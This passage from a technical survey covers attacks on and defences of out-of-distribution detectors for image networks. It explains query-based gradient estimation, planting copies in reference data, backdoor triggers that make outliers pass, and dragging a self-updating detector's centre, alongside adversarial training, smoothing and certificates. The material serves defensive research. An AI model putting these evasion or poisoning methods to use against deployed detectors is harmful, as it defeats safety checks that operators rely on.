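All the attacks on the score described so far use the network's weights. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker also needs the class averages and the covariance matrix, which depend on the training data. Keeping these secret gives little protection, because an attacker who has the network and some similar images can estimate them and attack a detector built from the estimates. In Borji's test, images optimised against one Mahalanobis detector were just as effective against another that used the same network but statistics from separate data.

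Engineers commonly add post-hoc detectors to pretrained networks that anyone can download. An attacker who knows which network a product uses therefore has most of what a white-box attack requires. Fine-tuning the network on private data changes its features, so the public version is a less exact copy.

If the network is secret, the attacker can develop the attack on a substitute network and transfer it. Kaya and colleagues describe their attack as moderately successful in this setting. Transfer should be harder against a distance detector than against a classifier alone, because the altered image must get the label the attacker wants from the unknown network and also have features close to that network's training features.

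Even the label alone often failed to transfer between networks for Borji's unrecognisable images. A second convolutional network kept the original label for 50% of the images made with the residual network, and a small vision transformer kept it for 25%. With larger ImageNet networks, the figure was 10% at a moderate perturbation size and zero at the largest. These images are an extreme case because the attack removes most of what different networks have in common, so small perturbations may transfer better.

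An attacker who can query the system may not need a substitute model. If the system returns the distance score, the attacker can estimate one entry of the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly and submitting the image again. Estimating the whole gradient this way takes 150,529 queries for a 224 by 224 colour image, including one for the original. Changing random combinations of pixels takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate. A system that returns only "accept" or "flag" reveals much less per query, so hiding the score and limiting the number of queries make the attack slower and harder.

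## Attacks on the detector's reference data

A distance detector accepts inputs that are close to its reference data, so an attacker who can add to that data can move the boundary until the detector accepts a given input, without disguising the input. Attackers can add data through training images collected from the web. If the detector keeps updating itself, anyone who can submit an input can also influence the update.

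### What a planted point does

Suppose a reference set holds 1,000 values of a single feature, all between −3 and 3, with mean 0 and variance 1. An attacker wants the detector to accept an input at 10 and plants copies of it in the set. These are the scores of that input:

| Copies planted | Distance to nearest neighbour | Distance to 10th neighbour | Distance to mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
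|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 7 | at least 7 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | at least 7 | 9.99 | 91 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.90 | 50 |

An attacker can defeat a nearest-neighbour detector by adding $k$ copies of an out-of-distribution image to its store, however many genuine examples the store holds. Sun and colleagues chose $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, and $k=1{,}000$ for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million, so the copies needed amount to about 0.1% of the store in each case. A larger $k$ helps, but an attacker who can add images in bulk can still add enough copies.

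The mean hardly moves, because each planted value carries only about 1/1,000 of the weight. The Mahalanobis distance falls faster because the copies also inflate the variance, but after ten copies the input is still seven standard deviations from the mean. However, one extreme value can shift an average any distance. A planted value of 10,010 would move the mean to 10. Scaling features to unit length prevents this, and so does rejecting distant points before computing the average.

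### Backdoors in the training data

Planted copies don't change the encoder, but an attacker who can alter the training data can also corrupt it with a backdoor, a learned response to a hidden pattern called a trigger. The network behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

*Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) presents a backdoor attack on OOD detectors. In-triggers make OOD images look in-distribution to the detector, and out-triggers make in-distribution images look OOD. The attacker can alter a tenth of the training images but has no access to the victim's network, so they develop the triggers on a substitute network trained on that tenth.

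To make in-triggers, the attacker first heavily distorts training images to stand in for OOD images. For each class, the attacker then uses projected gradient descent to find a pattern that makes the substitute network assign the distorted images to that class. The attacker adds this pattern to distorted images and puts them in the training set under the class label, so the victim's network learns to associate the pattern with the class.

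An out-trigger changes each pixel value by at most 4/255 and lowers the substitute network's confidence without changing its predicted label. The attacker adds each image with an out-trigger to the training set once under every class label, which trains the victim's network to make low-confidence predictions on images with the pattern.

These are AUROC values with the softmax baseline as the detector. The last column gives the range over seven published backdoor defences:

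| Training data | No triggers | Triggers | Triggers, after a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 84.1% | 2.3% | 9.2–15.8% |
| PubFig (faces) | 97.9% | 2.7% | 6.0–14.5% |
| ADNI (brain scans) | 95.3% | 1.9% | 8.2–14.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 7.3% | 6.1–15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.5% | 9.3% | 6.7–16.3% |

Nine older backdoor attacks left the AUROC on Cityscapes between 44% and 60%. They are designed to make a network confuse its known classes, which affects an OOD detector less. The defences were also designed for such attacks. One removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to perturbation, and another isolates training images that the network learns suspiciously fast.

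Distance scores did no better than the softmax. On Cityscapes, KNN's AUROC fell from 83.9% to 2.5%. The main exception was neuron removal on vision transformers, which brought the AUROC with triggers back to around 50%. The attack no longer reversed the ranking, but the detector still performed at about chance level.

The AUROC combines misses and false alarms because the attacker put triggers on both in-distribution and OOD images. For in-triggers alone on Cityscapes, the paper gives 19.8% in one comparison and 2.5% in another, though both appear to be the same test. The triggers are also adversarial perturbations, so they might have caused some of the damage even with clean training data.

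### Dragging a moving average

Against a detector that updates itself, the attacker only has to send inputs. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far this can go for a simple detector of network intrusions. It keeps an average $c$ of past inputs and flags anything further than a radius $r$ from it. An accepted input $x$ updates the average:

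$$c' = c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c)$$

The attacker submits points just inside the boundary, in the direction of the input they eventually want the detector to accept. Each point moves the centre by $r/n$. The boundary moves with it, so the next point can lie slightly further out. If $n$ is fixed, $i$ attack points move the centre by $i/n$ radii, so with enough points the attacker can move it any distance.

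If the detector instead keeps every point, each new point moves the centre less than the one before. After $i$ attack points, the centre has moved at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii, where $n$ is the initial number of points. Starting from 1,000 points, moving the centre by two radii takes 2,000 attack points if the number of stored points is fixed and about 6,400 if it grows. However, a detector that keeps every point also adapts ever more slowly to legitimate changes.

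Few attackers control all the traffic. If they control a share $\nu$, their points push the centre outwards while ordinary inputs pull it back, and the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. With $D$ for the displacement in radii, the two balance on average when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, so

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centre by an average of at most 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. This assumes that the detector goes on accepting ordinary inputs. Once the centre has moved far enough, some of them fall outside the boundary and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap $\alpha$ on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds the cap, the detector returns to a safe state and stops updating. The bound becomes

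$$D\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 10% of the traffic and a cap of 0.5%, that is 0.12 radii.

They applied the theory to recorded web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. Depending on the exploit, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. All the exploits lay within 0.18 radii of the boundary, so an attacker would need a larger share of the traffic for an input further out.

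### Detectors that learn from unlabelled inputs

More recent detectors update themselves to learn what OOD inputs look like. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed AdaODD in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. It starts with a nearest-neighbour store of training features and adds only test inputs that score clearly above or clearly below the threshold.

Adding OOD inputs to such a store can make the detector accept later OOD inputs, as an example in the paper shows. The store contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), with $k=1$ and a threshold of 1. An OOD input at (2, 2) has a distance of 1.41, so the detector flags it. If the store also contains an earlier OOD input at (2.5, 2.5), the distance drops to 0.71 and the detector accepts the input at (2, 2). AdaODD therefore multiplies distances to suspected OOD entries by a constant. With a constant of 2, the distance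 becomes 1.41 and the detector flags the input again. The paper reports that AdaODD reduced the miss rate by 23% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet.

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps suspected OOD inputs in a separate dictionary. An input's score rises with its similarity to the dictionary and falls with its similarity to the training features. When the dictionary is full, a more suspicious input replaces the least suspicious entry. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the miss rate on far OOD inputs was 24.7%, compared with 53.7% for KNN. The improvement on near OOD inputs was much smaller, with a miss rate of 57.0% compared with 61.2% for KNN. OODD did slightly worse than KNN on near OOD inputs when the training set was CIFAR-10.

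Neither method has labels, so each learns from its own guesses.

### How wrong entries lead to more wrong entries

Suppose an unusual but in-distribution image gets into a dictionary of suspected OOD inputs. Similar images now look more suspicious, which makes them likelier to get in as well. Balachandran models this with the dictionary's impurity $\rho$, the share of entries that are really in-distribution. If the probability that the next admission is wrong is $a+b\rho$, impurity rises while this probability is above $\rho$ and falls while it is below. It settles at

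$$\rho=\frac{a}{1-b}$$

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. Take $a=0.02$, so that a clean dictionary makes 2% of its admissions wrongly. With $b=0.5$, impurity settles at 4%. With $b=0.95$, a dictionary at 4% impurity makes 5.8% of its new admissions wrongly, so impurity keeps rising until it reaches 40%.

Balachandran tested this in the same 96 settings used to measure false alarm rates, with four families of encoder (two for images, one for text and one for documents). OOD inputs made up between 1% and 50% of each stream and arrived either at random or in bursts. In bursty streams with at most 10% OOD inputs, a dictionary detector modelled on OODD lost an average of 16.3 percentage points of AUROC compared with the same detector without updates. More than 90% of the dictionary's entries were wrong. A detector modelled on AdaODD, which added the most ordinary-looking inputs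 to its in-distribution store, lost 2.6 points.

Feedback is only part of the explanation. The tested dictionary admitted a fixed share of every batch. When OOD inputs are rare and come in bursts, most batches contain none, and every admission from such a batch is wrong whatever the dictionary holds. The fitted values of $a$ and $b$ separate the two causes:

| OOD share of the stream | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted impurity |
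|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At 1%, forced admissions account for nearly all the impurity. At 10%, they would produce an impurity of only 17% by themselves, and feedback raises it to 74%. Balachandran's headline value of $b$, 0.947, comes from pooling all the streams and is higher than any value in the table. Pooling probably exaggerates the feedback, because streams with few OOD inputs have both impure dictionaries and many wrong admissions.

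The published methods also differ from the tested versions. OODD decides whether to admit a new input by comparing it only with the fixed training features, so it lacks this feedback. Its dictionary can still fill with ordinary images when OOD inputs are scarce. AdaODD scores inputs against its own growing store, but it requires a clear margin and has no quota. The 16.3-point loss therefore shows the risk of a type of update rule more than it measures how either method performs.

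This result also comes from the same single-author preprint as the recalibration results, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Balachandran's own repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 11.4 points. The direction of the effect looks more dependable than its size. On a subset of 12 settings, the dictionary's AUROC fell at every admission quota, with losses ranging from 8 points when it admitted 5% of each batch to 37 points when it admitted half.

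### Judging admissions against a frozen set

Balachandran's remedy is to keep the dictionary's contents from affecting what is added to it, by having the gate compare each candidate with a reserve of in-distribution data collected before deployment and then frozen. In the tests, an input could enter only if its conformal p-value against that reserve was about 0.6% or less. At that threshold, a batch of 64 in-distribution inputs produces about 0.4 wrong admissions on average. An unlucky reserve could raise that average, but it is at most 0.62 with 95% confidence. These numbers don't depend on how impure the dictionary becomes.

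The gate also limits the expected share of wrong admissions in each batch to 10%, but that limit would not be enough without the strict p-value. The share counts as zero in a batch with no admissions, so a gate that admitted nothing but one wrong input every ten batches would meet the limit even though every entry in its dictionary was wrong.

The bound on wrong admissions holds even against an adaptive adversary who knows the code, the reserve and the full history, and chooses the number and features of the OOD inputs. Neither that knowledge nor those choices change how an ordinary input compares with the frozen reserve. The guarantee assumes that the reserve is clean, ordinary inputs haven't drifted away from it, and the attacker can't alter them.

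The bound limits the number of wrong entries more tightly than their share of the dictionary. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 OOD inputs on average, so the bound allows a dictionary that is about half wrong even if every OOD input gets in. The measured impurity in the main tests was much lower, at most 11.1%.

An attacker can still evade the detector. In one test with a clean dictionary, Balachandran moved the features of each OOD input part of the way towards its nearest neighbour in the reserve. Detection fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the features moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. The average false alarm rate did not rise. The attack changed the features directly, so the test doesn't show how much an attacker would have to change a real image.

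The gated dictionary didn't improve detection either. Balachandran split the permitted false alarms equally between the dictionary and the original distance score. On these features, the original score with the whole allowance caught a median of 11 percentage points more OOD inputs than the two together, so it would have been better to leave the reference set unchanged.

Kloft and Laskov's bound limits how far an attacker's points can shift the definition of normal, whereas Balachandran's limits how many normal inputs end up in a dictionary of abnormal ones. A frozen gate would help Kloft and Laskov's detector too. If it accepted points for the average only within $r$ of the original centre, an attacker with a share $\nu$ of the traffic could move the centre by at most $\nu$ radii on average, instead of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. The difference is negligible for a 10% share (0.10 against 0.11), but an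 attacker who controls all the traffic would be limited to one radius instead of having no limit. However, the detector could no longer follow legitimate traffic that moves outside the original boundary.

Freezing the reserve also doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the encoder. The gate and the detector both rely on the encoder's features, so an OOD image with a working in-trigger would pass both.

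## Training detectors to resist attack, and what stronger tests showed

The usual defence against attacks that change the input is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked images to give the right answer anyway. A classifier needs only its own training images for this, but a detector must also handle attacked OOD images. Most methods therefore add training outliers, which are images from outside the classes that stand in for future OOD inputs.

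### Training against the worst perturbation

Chen and colleagues, whose attack defeated the layer-weighted Mahalanobis detector, proposed a defence in the same paper. They call it ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure). If $F_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ out of $K$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\max_{\delta}\big[-\log F_y(x+\delta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\max_{\delta}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_k\log F_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

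where $y$ is the correct class and $\delta$ stays within the perturbation budget. Each maximum represents an attacker looking for the worst perturbation, and the minimisation adjusts the network to withstand it.

The loss term for outliers is lowest when all classes get the same probability. With ten classes, the minimum is $\log 10\approx2.30$. If the attacker raises one class to 91% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the term rises to 4.15. Training therefore pushes the top probability up for attacked in-distribution images and down for attacked outliers, so that the softmax baseline or ODIN can separate the two.

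Nobody can compute these maxima exactly, so Chen and colleagues approximated them with projected gradient descent (PGD), using two steps for a budget of 1/255. Their training outliers came from a large collection of web images with the CIFAR images removed. These are AUROC values for the softmax baseline trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets. The attack perturbed both in-distribution and OOD images.

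| Training | No attack | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 10.3% |
| Ordinary, with outliers | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial, without outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial, with unattacked outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% |

With ODIN as the detector, ALOE reached 92.7% under attack, 58.4 points higher than the strongest earlier detector in the comparison. Classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.1% to 93.9%.

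The miss rate was less encouraging, rising from 5.5% without an attack to 54.0% with one. On CIFAR-100, the attacked AUROC was only 61.2%, and classification accuracy fell by almost four points. Larger attack budgets also did more damage, with AUROC on CIFAR-10 falling from 83.3% at 2/255 to 75.5% at 4/255.

The same researchers proposed ATOM in 2021, which is more selective about the outliers it trains on. It repeatedly searches a large pool for outliers that still look in-distribution to the current network, because the network learns little from those it already rejects easily. ATOM trains the network to resist attacks on OOD images, but not on in-distribution ones.

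### A re-test with a larger budget

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argued that earlier tests had been too easy. ALOE's main test allowed a change of only one brightness level, and ATOM's did not attack the in-distribution images. The tests of OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers and trains the network to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones, attacked the classifier instead of the detector.

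The new test used PGD on the detection score itself, with a budget of 8/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that changes of this size don't alter what a person sees in the picture. They also trained ALOE and OSAD with the larger budget, so that the test attack wouldn't be stronger than the attacks used in training. They included helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which trains classifiers with less loss of accuracy than ordinary adversarial training.

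These are AUROC values for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD sets. OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the class probabilities to allow for unknown classes.

| Network and score | No attack | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, OpenMax | 80.5% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 20.8% |
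| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD (their own method) | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When the attack perturbed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, every earlier defence did worse than chance (50%). HAT came closest to chance, although it uses no outliers and wasn't designed for OOD detection.

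The last column is a severe test because, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out, attacking both sides effectively doubles the budget. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variances and each attack shifts one group, the results of the two single attacks imply a combined AUROC of 69% for ATD and 31% for ALOE, close to the measured values. The "OOD attacked" column is therefore more relevant for a system that faces only evasion. ALOE does slightly better than chance there, which is far too weak to rely on.

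### A discriminator trained on attacked images

ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, trains a small network to separate in-distribution features from OOD features directly. The features come from an encoder already trained with HAT. A second network, the generator, turns random noise into artificial features and learns to make them pass as in-distribution.

The discriminator trains on attacked in-distribution images, attacked photographs of food, which serve as real outliers, and the generator's artificial features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't attack the artificial features, since the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. In their tests, attacking these features made detection worse.

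ATD was the only method in the comparison to stay above chance when both groups were attacked, with an AUROC of 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 55.3% on CIFAR-100. This result depended on its encoder. With an ordinary encoder, ATD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.9% under attack and was only 70.6% even without an attack.

### Training outliers closer to the data

Photographs of food are a convenient choice of outlier, but they may have little in common with the OOD inputs that a medical or industrial system will meet. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, generate outliers to suit the training data:

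1. For each class name, find related words, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a training image and let a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, turn it into a new picture. CLIP steers the result towards one of the chosen descriptions.
3. Discard any picture that still matches the original class name too well.
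4. Adversarially train a classifier with an extra class for the generated pictures, and use the probability of that class as the distance score.

They compared these outliers with ImageNet photographs on tasks where a single class was in-distribution. The attack used 1,000 PGD steps on both kinds of image, with a budget of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for the scans and industrial photographs. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after the attack:

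| In-distribution data | ImageNet outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% → 69.3% | 87.4% → 70.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.0% → 42.8% | 99.4% → 94.6% |
| Head CT scans | 61.8% → 1.3% | 87.3% → 68.6% |
| Industrial products and textures | 64.6% → 0.0% | 61.5% → 14.9% |

The generated outliers made little difference for CIFAR-10, which ImageNet already resembles. They made a large difference for digits and CT scans, but the industrial detector still failed under attack.

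Mirzaei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for training on outliers close to the in-distribution data. Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 and a mean of 0 for in-distribution inputs and 2 for OOD inputs, and an attacker can move it by 0.5. If the training outliers also have a mean of 2, the best classifier puts its boundary halfway, at 1, and misclassifies 31% of each group under attack. If the training outliers have a mean of 6, the boundary moves to 3 and the classifier misses 93% of attacked OOD inputs.

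But this change affects only the boundary. The feature still ranks the inputs in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, and calibrating the threshold on in-distribution data would correct the error. The argument therefore doesn't explain why distant outliers lowered AUROC in the experiments. The case for varied outliers is stronger, because a detector trained on outliers in only one direction can fail on the opposite side, as in the earlier example with OOD means of 2 and −2.

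On the usual CIFAR-10 task, RODEO's AUROC, averaged over several OOD sets, was 93.2% without an attack and 69.5% with one, about the same as ATD's. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC under attack was 64.7%, about ten points higher than ATD's.

### Pulling features back to a stable point

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduces AROS, which needs no outlier images. AROS fits a Gaussian to each class's features from an adversarially trained encoder, then samples feature vectors from the low-density regions of these Gaussians to use as artificial outliers.

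The features then pass through a layer that changes them gradually according to a differential equation, $dz/dt=g(z)$. A point $z^*$ is an equilibrium if $g(z^*)=0$, because features there stop changing. Close to it, a small deviation $u$ approximately follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=Au$$

where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $z^*$. If every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part, the deviation dies out. With a single feature and $A=-2$, for example, it shrinks to $e^{-2}$, or 14% of its original size, after one unit of time.

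Training encourages stability by penalising layers whose derivatives don't meet a sufficient condition for it. A final layer separates the equilibria of in-distribution features from those of the artificial outliers. An attack that shifts the features slightly should then have little effect on the final score.

The theory covers only small deviations near an equilibrium. It doesn't establish how far a pixel change of 8/255 can move the features, and the penalties don't guarantee that the condition holds for a new input. The case for AROS therefore rests on experiments. These are AUROC values for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255 and both groups attacked:

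| Defence | No attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 36.2% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 35.9% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% |

AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks, and Lorenz and colleagues note that two of them are variants of PGD. On ImageNet, AROS averaged 79.8% over five OOD sets without an attack and 70.6% under PGD with a budget of 4/255.

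ATD and RODEO did much worse here than in their own papers. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute this to the choice of OOD images, because the earlier averages included easy sets such as handwritten digits. AROS also made many errors on this harder test, missing 39.3% of the CIFAR-100 images without an attack and 45.2% under PGD.

Only some of the comparisons are independent. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ALOE, ATOM and OSAD but had no part in designing them. ATD and RODEO, however, share several authors, and Mirzaei is the first author of both RODEO and AROS. The AROS results in the table come from its designers.

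The re-tests also disagree. On similar averages over OOD sets, ALOE fell from 84.3% to 28.7% in the 2022 test, but from 97.8% to 5.0% in the RODEO paper. The higher starting value suggests the RODEO team may have kept ALOE's original, smaller training budget. In the AROS paper, ALOE and ATD each have the same results on two OOD sets whether trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error. The large differences between methods are more credible than the exact figures.

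### Adding noise instead of retraining

These defences all require training, so an engineer can't add them to a finished network. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) offers a post-hoc alternative called ROSS. It makes 25 noisy copies of each input, computes an existing score for every copy and takes the median. If the median looks in-distribution, ROSS lowers the distance score further when the copies' scores agree closely, because OOD inputs tend to have less stable scores.

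More noise makes an attack less effective, but it also hides differences that the detector needs. These are AUROC values for CIFAR-10 with GEN, a score based on the spread of the class probabilities. The attack used 40 PGD steps at 8/255 and perturbed only one group at a time:

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
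| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1. With the best of the four scores they tried, ROSS reached about 59% under either attack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, none of the four exceeded 45%. ROSS did better against smaller perturbations of 2/255, with best results of about 81% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CIFAR-100. The noisy copies can be processed in parallel, and each image took 11.4 milliseconds instead of 9.6.

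### Distance scores on adversarially trained encoders

An engineer who wants to keep the Mahalanobis distance could apply it to an adversarially trained encoder. Mirzaei and Mathis tested this at 8/255 with both groups attacked. They also tested SODEF, an earlier classifier with a stabilised differential-equation layer, on which the AROS penalties are based. Each cell gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance before and after the attack:

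| Test | Ordinary encoder | Adversarially trained | SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.5% → 4.3% | 81.4% → 25.6% | 75.4% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 99.1% → 0.6% | 88.2% → 27.5% | 81.9% → 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 75.0% → 1.9% | 71.8% → 15.0% | 65.8% → 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 98.4% → 0.6% | 81.5% → 19.7% | 71.8% → 62.5% |

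Adversarial training raised the distance's AUROC under attack by 13 to 27 points, but left it well below chance. It also lowered the AUROC without an attack by 3 to 17 points. SODEF stayed above chance under attack but lost even more detection ability without one.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, with both groups attacked, the Mahalanobis distance scored 23.2% with ordinary adversarial training and 36.9% with HAT. Without an attack, the HAT encoder scored 78.9%, about 20 points below their vision transformer. That gap is partly due to the transformer's architecture and pretraining, but anyone who replaces the best available detector with a robust encoder still loses those 20 points.

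On the HAT encoder, the relative Mahalanobis distance was easier to attack than the plain distance, whereas Fort found it harder to attack on ordinary networks. Under attack, it scored 25.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.9% for the plain distance, although it scored nine points higher without an attack. It is therefore not clear that the low-variance directions the relative distance ignores are the weak point of an adversarially trained encoder.

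Training on attacked outliers didn't reliably improve detection by Mahalanobis distance either. With an ALOE encoder, the distance's AUROC under attack was 13.2% on CIFAR-10, lower than with ordinary adversarial training, but 26.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 10.8% for ordinary adversarial training. ALOE trains the network to give correct class probabilities for outliers, but doesn't directly control how far the outliers' features lie from the class averages.

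### How to test a defence

A sound test attacks the complete detector, from the pixels to the final score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed why by attacking OSAD in two ways, using only in-distribution images. Attacking the classifier left the detector's AUROC at 81.3%, almost the same as without an attack, while attacking the detection score lowered it to 54.4%.

The main ROSS tests fall short of this standard because they attack the underlying score without the median and the stability adjustment. In a smaller test with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, Stoica and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that averages gradients over random noise. The detector's AUROC was about three points higher under this attack than under the simpler one. They argue that the simpler attack has more precise gradients when there is so little noise. But an attacker who knows the complete detector can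 always use the simpler attack, so the best adaptive attack can't be weaker than that. The result shows that this adaptive attack was poor, and a better one might do more damage than either attack tested.

The test should also attack in-distribution and OOD images separately before attacking both together. On CIFAR-100, ATOM had an AUROC of 72.8% when only the OOD images were attacked, but 8.9% when only the in-distribution images were. Attacking only the OOD images would not have shown how easily someone could force false alarms. Error rates at a threshold fixed on clean calibration data are worth reporting too.

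A defence can also seem strong because it hides the gradients that the attack needs. Rounding a distance score to whole numbers, for example, makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the score is no harder to change. To check for this, a tester can create attacks on other networks and try them on the detector, or use attacks that need only the detector's outputs. If either does more damage than PGD, the PGD result overstates the detector's robustness.

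ATD passed a check of this kind. Attacks transferred from seven other detectors lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 86.5% at worst, while the direct attack lowered it to 69.3%. The transferred attacks were single-step, so the check could have missed a subtler problem.

AROS's results need particularly careful interpretation because a layer that shrinks perturbations also shrinks the gradients that attacks such as PGD rely on. With an ordinary encoder in place of the adversarially trained one, AROS scored a surprisingly high 56.7% under PGD on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. AutoAttack gives some reassurance about the full method, since one of its four attacks uses no gradients and the AUROC fell only to 78.9%. But AutoAttack is generic, and an attack designed around AROS's differential equation could be stronger.

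Finally, the tester should try budgets well above the one used in training. With no limit, the attacker can submit any picture, so the AUROC should fall to almost zero as the budget grows, for any detector that works on clean images. If it levels off at a higher value, the attack has probably missed inputs that would fool the detector.

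## Guarantees against attack and their limits

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. The ATOM paper reported near-perfect detection under attack at a budget of 8/255. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked the published CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.01, about a third as large, and its AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell to 14.4%. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the detector's decision on a given input, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

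### A certificate from the triangle inequality

For a nearest-neighbour distance, the proof takes two steps. First, suppose an attack moves the input's features by some distance $m$. By the triangle inequality, the distance to each stored vector changes by at most $m$, so the distance to the nearest one, or to the $k$-th nearest, also changes by at most $m$. Second, suppose the encoder never moves the features by more than $L$ times the length of the change to the input. An input that starts at distance $d$ then has a score of at least

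$$s(x+\delta)\;\ge\;d-L\,\|\delta\|$$

With a threshold $t$, the detector keeps flagging the input for every change shorter than

$$\frac{d-t}{L}$$

For $d=1.8$, $t=1.0$ and $L=4$, this radius is 0.2. The same argument shows that an accepted input at distance $d$ stays accepted under every change shorter than $(t-d)/L$, so no such change can force a false alarm.

A radius of 0.2 is small. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by one brightness level is a change of Euclidean length $\sqrt{3072}/255\approx0.217$, slightly more than the certificate covers. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change has length 1.52, so the certificate covers a uniform change of only about an eighth of a level.

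$L$ is also hard to keep low. The usual bound multiplies the largest stretch that each layer allows. In the earlier example of spectral normalization, ten residual blocks could stretch a difference by a factor of up to 58, which would reduce the radius from 0.2 to 0.014. The true safe radius may be much larger, because the layers rarely all stretch the same change by their maximum, but this bound doesn't account for that.

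Scaling all the features down doesn't change the radius, because it divides $L$, $d$ and $t$ by the same factor. If the detector normalises features to unit length, $d$ can't exceed 2, the greatest distance between two unit vectors, so the radius is at most $(2-t)/L$, or 0.25 in the example. Normalisation can also raise $L$, because dividing a feature vector of length 0.1 by its length magnifies small movements perpendicular to it tenfold.

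The Mahalanobis distance adds another factor. Its square root is the Euclidean distance after multiplying the features by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which stretches them most in the direction of least variance, by $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance. For unsquared distances, the radius is therefore

$$\frac{(d-t)\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}{L}$$

In the earlier two-class example, point B is 6 standard deviations from the nearest average, and the smallest variance is 0.25. With a threshold of 3 and $L=4$, its certified radius is $3\times0.5/4=0.375$. Adding a third feature with a variance of 0.0001 would reduce the radius to 0.0075, even if B had an ordinary value for that feature. The same low-variance directions that made house numbers detectable therefore weaken the certificate. Shrinkage raises $\lambda_{\min}$ and so enlarges the radius.

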